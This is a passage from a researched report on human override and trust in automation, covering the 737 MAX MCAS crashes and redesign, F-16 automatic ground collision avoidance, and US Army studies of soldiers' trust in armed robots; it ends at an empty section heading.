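The crew used the correct switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser trim 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, and a third MCAS command a few seconds later did not move the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still 2.3 units from where it had been before MCAS acted. At the 0.2 degrees per second that the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives for the pilots' electric trim, the captain would have needed to hold his thumb switch for another 11 or 12 seconds before the power was cut to restore it. Instead, the pilots had to pull on the column with a force of 80 to 110 pounds to hold the nose up. The nose rose when both pulled and sank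 when only one did.

The pilots could now move the stabiliser only with the wheel beside each pilot's knee, which turns it through cables. A little over a minute after the cut-out, the first officer tried the wheel and told the captain it was not working. The force needed to turn the wheel increases with airspeed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position. Air pressure on a surface grows with the square of speed, so at 375 knots, the highest speed in this phase of the flight, it was 2.25 times what it would have been at 250 knots. Pulling on the column put extra load on the tail, which made the wheel even harder to turn. Manuals for early 737s described a workaround in which the pilots eased off the column, turned the wheel quickly and then pulled again. Each repetition lets the nose drop, which is frightening close to the ground.

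The aircraft was fast because the engines stayed close to take-off thrust throughout. The false sensor reading had also disrupted the automatic throttle, which stopped receiving valid commands. The cockpit display kept showing "ARM" and gave no explicit alert. The pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back themselves, but they did not. They could not move the trim wheel, and they seem to have restored electric power so that their thumb switches would work again. This also let MCAS move the stabiliser again. All 157 people aboard died.

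### What a usable override requires

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS for both crews that used them. But an override also requires the crew to notice that something is wrong, identify the problem and know the remedy, and then to have enough time and strength to apply it.

Boeing expected pilots to notice a stabiliser fault from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column. But the wheel also turns in normal flight, because another automatic function trims the aircraft as its speed changes. On each of these flights, other problems began before MCAS acted. On Ethiopian 302, the captain's column had been shaking for 76 seconds when MCAS first acted.

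Identifying the fault was harder. One bad sensor produced a stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and on the Ethiopian flight it also produced an anti-ice caution. When the overspeed warning also sounded, the captain had simultaneous warnings that he was flying too slowly and too fast. The earlier Lion Air crew went through three checklists. A crew that compared instruments could infer that the left side was faulty, but before November 2018 no information available to pilots linked such a fault to the stabiliser. The runaway stabiliser checklist was for continuous movement, whereas MCAS paused whenever a pilot trimmed against it.

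Pilots had to know to trim back to normal before cutting power to the electric trim. The FAA's November procedure mentioned this sequence only in a note, which said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting out the trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to make sure the manual gave the sequence enough emphasis.

Two design changes also made experience with older 737s less useful. On those aircraft, pulling the control column back stopped the electric motor from trimming nose-down. Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS, which had to work when a pilot was pulling back towards a stall. Older models also had separate switches for automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could turn off the first and keep the second. On the MAX, the cut-out switches turned off both.

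Suppose 95% of crews meet each of the five requirements: noticing, identifying, knowing, having time and having strength. If the five are independent, only 0.95^5, or about 77%, of crews will meet all of them. In these accidents they were not independent, because every second spent identifying the fault let the aircraft accelerate, which increased the strength the crew would need. An override can therefore pass separate tests of each step and still fail when a crew has to do them all in sequence.

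### The four-second assumption

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", meaning that it might add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. Boeing checked this with its pilots in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The NTSB found that the engineers did not simulate the failed sensor. The test pilots therefore faced a single clear fault, without the shaking control column and disagreeing instruments that the airline crews also had to deal with.

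Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem readily and trim away the extra force at once. FAA guidance for flight tests often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily handle. The captain of Ethiopian 302 pulled on the column early, but he did not use the trim switch until 14 seconds after MCAS began, by which time it had moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. The Lion Air pilots also took longer than Boeing had assumed, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019).

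The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures for pilot response times. The three-second allowance dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It was also meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do. The panel cited FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. It also cited a 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams in which airline pilots responded slowly to unexpected emergencies.

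Repeated activations exposed another weak assumption, that the crew would return the aircraft to normal trim after each one. Boeing had therefore concluded that several false activations were no worse than one. But a crew that recovers only 2 degrees after each 2.5-degree activation loses half a degree every time, and after five activations the aircraft is as far out of trim as if the crew had ignored one completely.

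Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance, so the criticism applies to the regulator as well as the manufacturer. But the panel found that Boeing had broken its own design instructions by relying on pilots to deal with MCAS faults before trying to eliminate the faults or add warnings. Eliminating faults first is practical because it is much easier to show that software ignores a faulty sensor than to show that crews will cope with one. Suppose a sensor fails in a way that triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to cope. By the method that gave 59 operators for the gun turret, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 crews in a row to cope to support that claim with 95% confidence.

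The NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers reassess the hazards, taking into account every resulting alert, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpits to direct crews to the most urgent action when several alerts occur at once. The NTSB compared the two MAX crews' difficulties with those of the Air France 447 crew.

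### The missing manual entry and the missing alert

Boeing had described MCAS in a draft of the pilots' operating manual and then removed the description. Because of this, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need did not fully understand the function and could not judge whether pilots needed to learn about it. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that board about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

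Boeing's own safety analysis depended on pilots stepping in if MCAS failed, so they needed to know about it. The argument for leaving it out of the manuals was that it was supposed to work in the background, in rare conditions, and that manuals describing every line of software would be useless.

The MAX was also meant to have an alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later update. Lion Air had not bought the display. The alert would not have mentioned the stabiliser, and it might have added to the many messages pilots already had to deal with. It would have been most useful on the ground because, as The Jakarta Post (2019) reports from the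 Indonesian findings, the earlier crew could not document the error without it and so could not direct mechanics to the faulty sensor.

### The dispute over the crews

The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). They included the design of MCAS and the sensor's faulty calibration, as well as the crew's flying, handling of checklists and communication. Instructors had seen weaknesses in these crew skills during training.

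The Ethiopian report gave repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by a false sensor reading, as the only probable cause. American and French investigators objected that it had neglected the crew's performance, and both took the unusual step of publishing their comments separately, as Flightradar24 reported. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but held that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in force. France's BEA pointed to the captain's attempts to engage the autopilot during a stall warning, the crew's limited use of electric trim, and their failure to reduce thrust. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that ignoring such factors meant missing important safety lessons. In further comments, the NTSB (2023) also disputed several of the report's findings,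 and thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, whereas the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault.

French investigators reached a similar view to the NTSB, whose view might otherwise be discounted because it represents the country that built the aircraft. The recorded data also support them on thrust and trim. The crew could have reduced thrust, which would have made both the column and the wheel easier to move. It is equally clear that without MCAS there would have been nothing to recover from, and that this crew identified the fault quickly and used the switches that the FAA had told them to use.

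These positions conflict less than they appear to. The crew could probably have saved the aircraft by performing better, but a design that depended on their doing so was still unsafe. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, but Ethiopian 302's first officer was a new pilot who had gone straight to the MAX. Three crews encountered a false MCAS activation; each responded differently, and only one landed. In its 2019 report, the NTSB itself endorsed the principle that designers should limit the consequences of any human error.

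### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's (2021) review of Boeing's changes were MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands.

| | Original MAX | Redesigned MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS uses one | MCAS acts only if both agree |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after the pilot trims | Once for each period of high angle of attack |
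| Limit | Successive activations can overpower the column | Pilots can always counter MCAS with the column alone |
| Disagreement alert | Only with an optional display | On every aircraft |
| Training | Nothing on MCAS | Revised manuals and a simulator session |

Boeing said the software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever recurring. The limit on MCAS is the most important change for the override, because a crew that hasn't identified the problem can still keep control by pulling back, which is the first thing any pilot does when the nose drops. The crew no longer depends on finding two switches and should seldom need them, much as F-16 pilots seldom need to override their automatic ground collision avoidance.

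Comparing the sensors introduces a degraded mode. If they disagree, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and indicates this to the crew, and the aircraft flies without the function that Boeing added to make it handle acceptably. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked the FAA to consider warning crews about the reduced safety margin with MCAS off. Boeing's test flights during the panel's review, with turns at up to about twice the force of gravity, showed nothing unsafe.

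### Certification reform and the latest MAX models

The FAA had delegated much of the MAX's approval to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The review also heard reports that some of these employees faced undue pressure. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their systems to the FAA, gives the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and adds requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how pilots will respond.

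It also barred the FAA, after two years, from approving airliners whose crew alerts did not meet current standards. The 737's alerts did not meet them. Boeing had obtained exceptions for the MAX partly by arguing that differences from the previous 737 might confuse pilots who flew both. That concern is reasonable, but it has also helped keep an old alerting system in production. In December 2022, Congress exempted the two models still awaiting approval, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on condition that Boeing make further safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

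The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software and cockpit alerts, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). The MAX 10 followed on October 20. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), it is the first airliner certified under the Act's full requirements. It has an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one, so the system also checks them against an estimate from other flight data. Newly certificated 737s must have the improvements from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

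Pilots will also get a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings. On both accident flights, a false stall warning that the crews could not easily stop distracted them from just after take-off until impact. But the stall warning on Air France 447 was real, so crews will need a checklist for confirming from other instruments that a warning is false before they silence it.

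## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16: how pilots came to accept it

US Air Force F-16 pilots have come to trust the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), even though it takes control from them far more abruptly than MCAS did. It steers the aircraft away from the ground moments before it would crash, then returns control. The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

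*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit voice told him to pull up and his instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a blackout incapacitates a pilot for 28 seconds, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), so no warning could have saved him.

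### When the system takes control

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system works. The software locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map, projects its path, and compares that path with a profile of the ground nearby. It also models the recovery manoeuvre to find the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. Just before that moment, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the threat has passed.

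The timing of the automatic recovery comes from flight tests in 1997. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The tests showed that pilots would accept a recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget, and it also has to cover errors in the map, the sensors and the model of the aircraft. In a dive like the student's, at 900 feet per second or more, 1.5 seconds is at least 1,350 feet.

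The nuisance budget is also why a better warning would not have been enough. Pilots need at least 2 seconds to respond to a warning and begin a proper recovery, even when they know where the ground is. A warning that allows 2 seconds comes half a second too early for the budget, and a later one may not leave time to recover. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can avoid nuisance warnings entirely, so the recovery had to be automatic. Pilots had switched off earlier warning systems because of unnecessary alerts. A Pentagon study of fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems.

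### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system's main purpose therefore comes last. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the software does nothing unless it can establish that there is a danger and that acting would make the flight safer.

A hypothetical example shows why this order makes sense. If a squadron made 60,000 low passes a year and the system intervened unnecessarily in one of every thousand, the squadron would get 60 unwanted 5-g pull-ups a year. The real system saved about a dozen F-16s in its first nine years. A pilot might reasonably switch off a system that intervened unnecessarily that often, and it would then save nobody. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites a study in which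 a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

The same ranking determines what happens when something fails. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system must not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, or during refuelling, landing, or flight at low speed or a high angle of attack. MCAS, by contrast, acted on one faulty sensor. Staying inactive is a sensible response to bad data because the pilot is already flying the aircraft. But this leaves the pilot unprotected, and a pilot who doesn't know the system is inactive may still rely on it, as the Asiana crew did with their autothrottle. The requirements therefore include telling the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for the system to work.

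### What the pilot sees and can override

Before the system activates, two arrowheads (chevrons) appear at the left and right of the head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the pilot. They move towards each other and meet when the recovery begins. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up first, so that the system does not activate. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, choose a level of protection, or switch the system off.

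Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that test pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Some valued the advance notice, but others feared that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

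### Test pilots and engineers before 2014

Work on the system began in 1984 and took 30 years, at one point with Swedish help because American money had run out. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports "fierce resistance" from pilots. Some decision makers believed that good pilots don't crash and so wouldn't need the system. Its advocates therefore said it would improve combat ability as well as safety.

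Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system, using surveys, interviews and observation. Several said the system would help their colleagues but they did not need it themselves. The researchers also came across rumours, including one that the system had failed in a crash, though the aircraft involved did not have it installed. Yet most pilots were comfortable with a high level of automation, in which the computer does the whole job and then reports its actions to the human.

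Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) analysed test pilots' views in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and concluded that pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre also helped. Pilots already knew how to roll level and pull up, so they could predict what the aircraft would do once the system took over.

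Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 of the system's engineers and interviewed 12. The project also planned a study of managers. Four-fifths of the engineers chose the same level of automation as most of the pilots. Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and some said the teams' reputation had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it.

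Both groups also marked their trust on a graph whose diagonal represented perfect calibration. Their marks started below the diagonal, indicating distrust, and moved closer to it with experience, but stayed slightly below. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the pilots themselves rated both the system's capability and their trust in it. If they had overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly, their marks would still have fallen on the diagonal. People who had helped build and test the system were also likely to think well of it.

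### Line pilots from 2015 to 2018

The Air Force began installing the system in autumn 2014, which let researchers follow ordinary F-16 pilots as they got used to it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's interviews, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years. The activation rates in the table appear to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.

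| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Moderate at best, highly variable | Moderate to high | Very high, universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Knowledge of the system | Little, with much confusion | Growing | Part of pilot training |

In the first year, errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with the system off or switched it off for formation flights. Technical explanations of the errors helped, as they had with the students in Dzindolet's experiment. An early save also raised trust. The first save that the Air Force credited to the system was in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

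Lyons describes the student's rescue, which the Air Force released on video in September 2016, as the tipping point. By the third year it had become "kind of legendary", and another save, of a student and an instructor, had confirmed pilots' opinion. Pilots had also begun to practise with the Pilot Activated Recovery System, a related function that lets a pilot start the recovery manoeuvre deliberately, so they could feel what the automation would do without coming close to crashing.

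In the second year, pilots began to worry about a new kind of nuisance activation, but their trust kept rising. Lyons reports that they understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over the system, and that a fix was coming. The plant operators in Lee's study had similarly learned to work around a continuing fault. Nuisance activations seem more likely to cause disuse when pilots can neither predict nor explain them.

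The rise in trust may partly reflect who answered the survey. The sample shrank by almost half in three years, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less inclined to respond. The researchers also gave their results to engineers, who used them to improve the system, so pilots in the third year were judging a slightly different system than pilots in the first year.

Few of the pilots had direct evidence of how well the system worked. If the activation rates count pilots, about two-thirds had never experienced an activation even in the third year, and had to rely on training, stories and videos. A video of a rescue is good evidence that the system can work, but it does not show how often the system fails to act. Lyons (2017), in *Trust in Automation Research*, therefore advises organisations to share failures as well as successes.

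The worry that pilots would take more risks is unresolved. Three of Koltai's 15 test pilots said having the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower. In the first two years of the field study, pilots who trusted the system more were not significantly more likely to say it let them fly more aggressively. But pilots may not notice or admit such a change, so recorded altitudes would be better evidence. By the third year, units were also using the chevrons for strafing (attacking ground targets with the gun) in training and operations. This could help pilots pull out in time, or it could be the use that some test pilots had feared.

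### Saves, remaining gaps and other aircraft

In a November 2023 paper, Hobbs and Li credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s (some F-16s carry two people), the highest count published by Air Force researchers. AFRL's page still lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when a conscious pilot might still have pulled up.

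The designers expected the system to prevent up to 98% of crashes like those in the historical record. FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 system has had no accidents of this type since its introduction. Even if that record is complete, 12 successes without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the system works at least 78% of the time, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05. The case for 98% therefore depends mainly on flight tests and analysis of past crashes. The figure also does not cover other dangers, such as mid-air collisions, for which the Air Force and Lockheed Martin have developed a separate system.

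The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL. The F-35 programme office expected it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to put it on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

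Taiwan is still waiting for the system. After one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, it wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask him to speed up the work, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The Americans released new flight software for testing in July.

### Did design win the pilots over?

Auto GCAS has an unusually narrow task, rarely activates and may save the pilot's own life. Pilots might have accepted almost any system with those advantages, so the F-16 case doesn't show that they accepted Auto GCAS because its designers took trust seriously.

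The surveys give some support to this simpler explanation. In the first year, pilots' trust depended mostly on how well they thought the system performed and how much they thought it benefited them. In the second year, only performance was a significant predictor. Pilots who said they understood the system trusted it slightly more in the first year, but this effect was not significant once the researchers controlled for the other answers. However, the performance scale included the statement "Auto-GCAS is reliable", and the trust scale included "I can count on Auto-GCAS to work when needed". These statements are so similar that a strong correlation between the two scales is to be expected. Lyons also suspects that by the second year nearly everyone gave high ratings for understanding and benefit, which would hide their effects on trust.

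Pilots switched off the older warning systems, even though these had the same narrow task as Auto GCAS and were also meant to save the pilot's life. A narrow task and an obvious benefit were therefore not enough to win pilots' acceptance. Auto GCAS differed in acting later and in flying the recovery itself. The comparison is imperfect because an automatic recovery also offers more than a warning, especially to an unconscious pilot, but it still supports the test pilots' view that avoiding nuisance activations was essential.

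Pilots' trust was moderate at best in the first year, and some units kept the system off, even though the chevrons, the nuisance budget and the 5-g manoeuvre were already in place. Over the next two years pilots received training, practice recoveries and explanations of errors, and saves were well publicised. The field study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each of these contributed. Most plausibly, the design prevented unwanted activations that would have turned pilots against the system, and experience and evidence then won them over.

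### What carries over to systems with wider tasks

The method behind the nuisance budget could be useful elsewhere. Designers can measure when skilled operators would act for themselves and have the automation wait until after that point. This works only if the automation can still do its job after waiting. A system that flies a whole air battle has to act continuously, so it has no equivalent of the last 1.5 seconds to wait for.

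Auto GCAS can do nothing when in doubt because a pilot is flying the aircraft. This approach is also harder to copy when automation is flying, because doing nothing may leave nobody in control. Designers then have to provide another safe action, such as circling at a safe height.

Even a slightly broader task makes the system harder to predict. Large aircraft cannot rely on a fighter's single steep pull-up, and *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* examines methods that choose among three or five escape paths. A crew would then have to anticipate both when the software will act and which path it will choose.

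Hobbs and colleagues want to use the same arrangement to supervise more complex automation. A simple, well-tested monitor would watch a complicated controller, possibly a neural network, and take over when the controller was about to break a safety rule. Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, and in the F-16 the complicated controller is the pilot. With such a monitor, an operator could trust an aircraft not to hit the ground without having to trust everything else its software does.

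But a monitor can enforce only a rule that it can check. Terrain is fixed and mapped, and pilots agree that they don't want to hit it. A rule against firing on friendly aircraft is just as easy to state, but to enforce it a monitor would have to identify friendly aircraft correctly, which the Patriot batteries' software failed to do.

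## US Army trials of armed robots: measuring soldiers' trust

Researchers studied F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS after the Air Force had put it into service. The US Army is trying to measure soldiers' trust in armed robots earlier, while engineers can still change the machines. The Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023, and it does much of this work. The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* explains that there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

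In April 2025 CaTE published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), the guidebook gives recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and addresses both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. CaTE's studies of soldiers could help testers compare a weapon's performance with what operators believe about it, a comparison the Pentagon's weapons directive does not require.

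### Six events and 114 soldiers

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, collected the data.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Wargamed two attacks without robots, and with the robots expected by 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
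| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | After each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | Afterwards |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought a mock enemy with simulated munitions, by day and night, over three weeks | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions (11 drone users) |
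| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones; 6 trained with a four-legged robot's gun | Before and after training, and after using the weapon |

Researchers also spent a month with soldiers around the force-on-force exercise, starting before the soldiers had any training on the new equipment. They attached audio recorders to commanders and operators, put body cameras on operators, and filmed missions from tripods. Such recordings could show whether a soldier who rates a drone highly still checks it constantly. In the virtual environment, the team also measured how well the soldiers performed and how much they relied on the equipment. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data when they wrote the paper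 and reported no trust scores, so it describes a way to collect evidence on calibration but doesn't show whether any soldier's trust was well calibrated.

The live-fire event with drones came closest to a test of calibration. Soldiers worked in three groups whose drones had different levels of success, so the groups should have given different ratings if their trust was well calibrated. But the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers working with it aligned the weapon's sights and completed a round of practice.

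The researchers call the loss of the drones an important data point, and soldiers would have had good reason to trust the drones less afterwards. But the loss also meant that every group experienced a serious unplanned failure, so ratings collected afterwards would reflect both the planned differences and the breakdowns.

Ratings at the end of a mission can also miss changes in trust during it. In Lee's pasteurisation plant, the effect of a brief fault on trust faded over several trials. A soldier who stopped trusting a drone in the morning and trusted it again by evening might give the same rating as one whose trust never changed.

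### Does the questionnaire measure trust?

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire, with advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, because general trust scales do not cover combat. It asked whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire, protecting a flank and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers then checked the questionnaire with factor analysis.

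Factor analysis is a way to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Suppose pupils take a test with algebra and spelling questions. Those who do well on one algebra question tend to do well on the others, but not necessarily on spelling. The analysis would find two groups, called factors, which someone could name by reading the questions. Each question also gets a loading, a number that shows how strongly its answers are related to the factor and whether they rise or fall as the factor rises.

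A clear measure of trust should produce one main factor, or several that make sense as parts of trust. The soldiers' answers produced four. One concerned whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was odd because positive questions about trust loaded on it negatively.

The factors did not line up as the researchers expected of a trust measure. This is a greater concern than the negative loadings, which need not be a problem by themselves because reversing all of a factor's signs does not change how well it fits the answers. The researchers concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly. They thought confusing questions might be partly responsible, including some that asked two things at once. A soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but hard to control has no good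 answer to "The robot is accurate and easy to control."

The sample may also have contributed. The three events that supplied the answers had at most 67 participants, which is few for a factor analysis. The participants were rating drones, four-legged robots and planning software, so some of the patterns may reflect differences between these systems. Until the laboratory resolves this, a higher total score could mean that soldiers trust a robot more, or only that they find it less dangerous.

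### What soldiers ask for

The same laboratory also asked soldiers what they wanted from autonomous weapons. In Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues' *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), respondents asked for status displays, emergency stops, and success and failure rates from similar missions. They also wanted evidence from soldiers who had used the system in adverse conditions and from independent testers.

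In written answers, soldiers said a weapon should tell friend from foe with at least 90% accuracy, and some wanted 100%. Another 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they would act on its output, and their average answers were between 70% and 80%. The two sets of answers may not conflict, because the 22 were considering several stages of an attack, not only the decision to fire. But 22 people are too few to set a threshold, and even an AI whose stated confidence matches its accuracy will be wrong one time in four when its confidence is 75%.

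The researchers acknowledge that their questions were hard to read, did not clearly distinguish semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons, and invited soldiers to speculate about machines they had not used. *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system* (Barth, 2026) describes a more recent experiment at the laboratory, in which soldiers tried eight controllers for remotely operated ground vehicles. Some preferred one type but performed better with another, so preferences are not a safe guide even when soldiers have used the equipment.

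### Good scores and low trust at Fort Carson

Both trust ratings and performance scores are available from an earlier Army experiment. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, a platoon tried armed robotic vehicles that soldiers controlled from inside another armoured vehicle. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, report scores for four robot crews (eight soldiers in all), each in seven live-fire engagements.

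Crews needed a score of at least 70 out of 100 to qualify. The four crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. Three of them together qualified in 20 of 21, but the fourth, the least experienced, qualified in only three of seven because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

The crews rated the robotic vehicles on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral:

| Statement about the vehicle | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
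|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of autonomy | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. In reviews after the exercise, they expressed concern about safety and reliability. The systems were still in development, and Brewer and colleagues think soldiers may have struggled to see what was wrong when something failed. The vehicle also had technical faults and a speed limit in autonomous mode.

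Gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous driving low although they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners. Relying on a crewmate's experience is sensible, but it means the gunners' ratings are not independent evidence about the vehicle.

### Disuse or sound judgement?

The gunnery scores don't show whether the crews were wrong to do so much by hand, because a crew that scored well partly by hand might have scored higher or lower with more automation. The scores also measured how quickly crews found and destroyed targets, whereas much of the soldiers' reluctance was about autonomous driving.

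Brewer and colleagues' findings suggest that the crews' caution was reasonable, since the prototype had technical faults and had to drive slowly in autonomous mode. The researchers did not publish a record of when crews at Fort Carson used autonomous driving or how well it worked. The case for disuse is stronger with the Army's Shadow drone. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) note in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* that operators reject its highly reliable automatic landing and instead land manually using a long checklist, which increases the risk of human error.

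To find out, testers could have crews drive similar stretches of ground in both modes, in random order, and record the time taken and any faults. They could then let the crews choose a mode and log each choice. Suppose two crews each cover 100 stretches and drive 88 of them by hand. The comparison runs might then show the following:

| | Driven by hand where autonomous mode was at least as good | Driven by hand where the crew was better |
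|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 70 | 18 |
| Crew B | 8 | 80 |

Both crews could give the vehicle the same low rating, but Crew A took over on 70 stretches where autonomous mode would have helped, while Crew B was nearly always right to take over. Crew A might still have judged reasonably from what it could see. If the display didn't show where autonomous mode worked well, the remedy would be a better display or more training.

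### Designing an exercise that tests calibration

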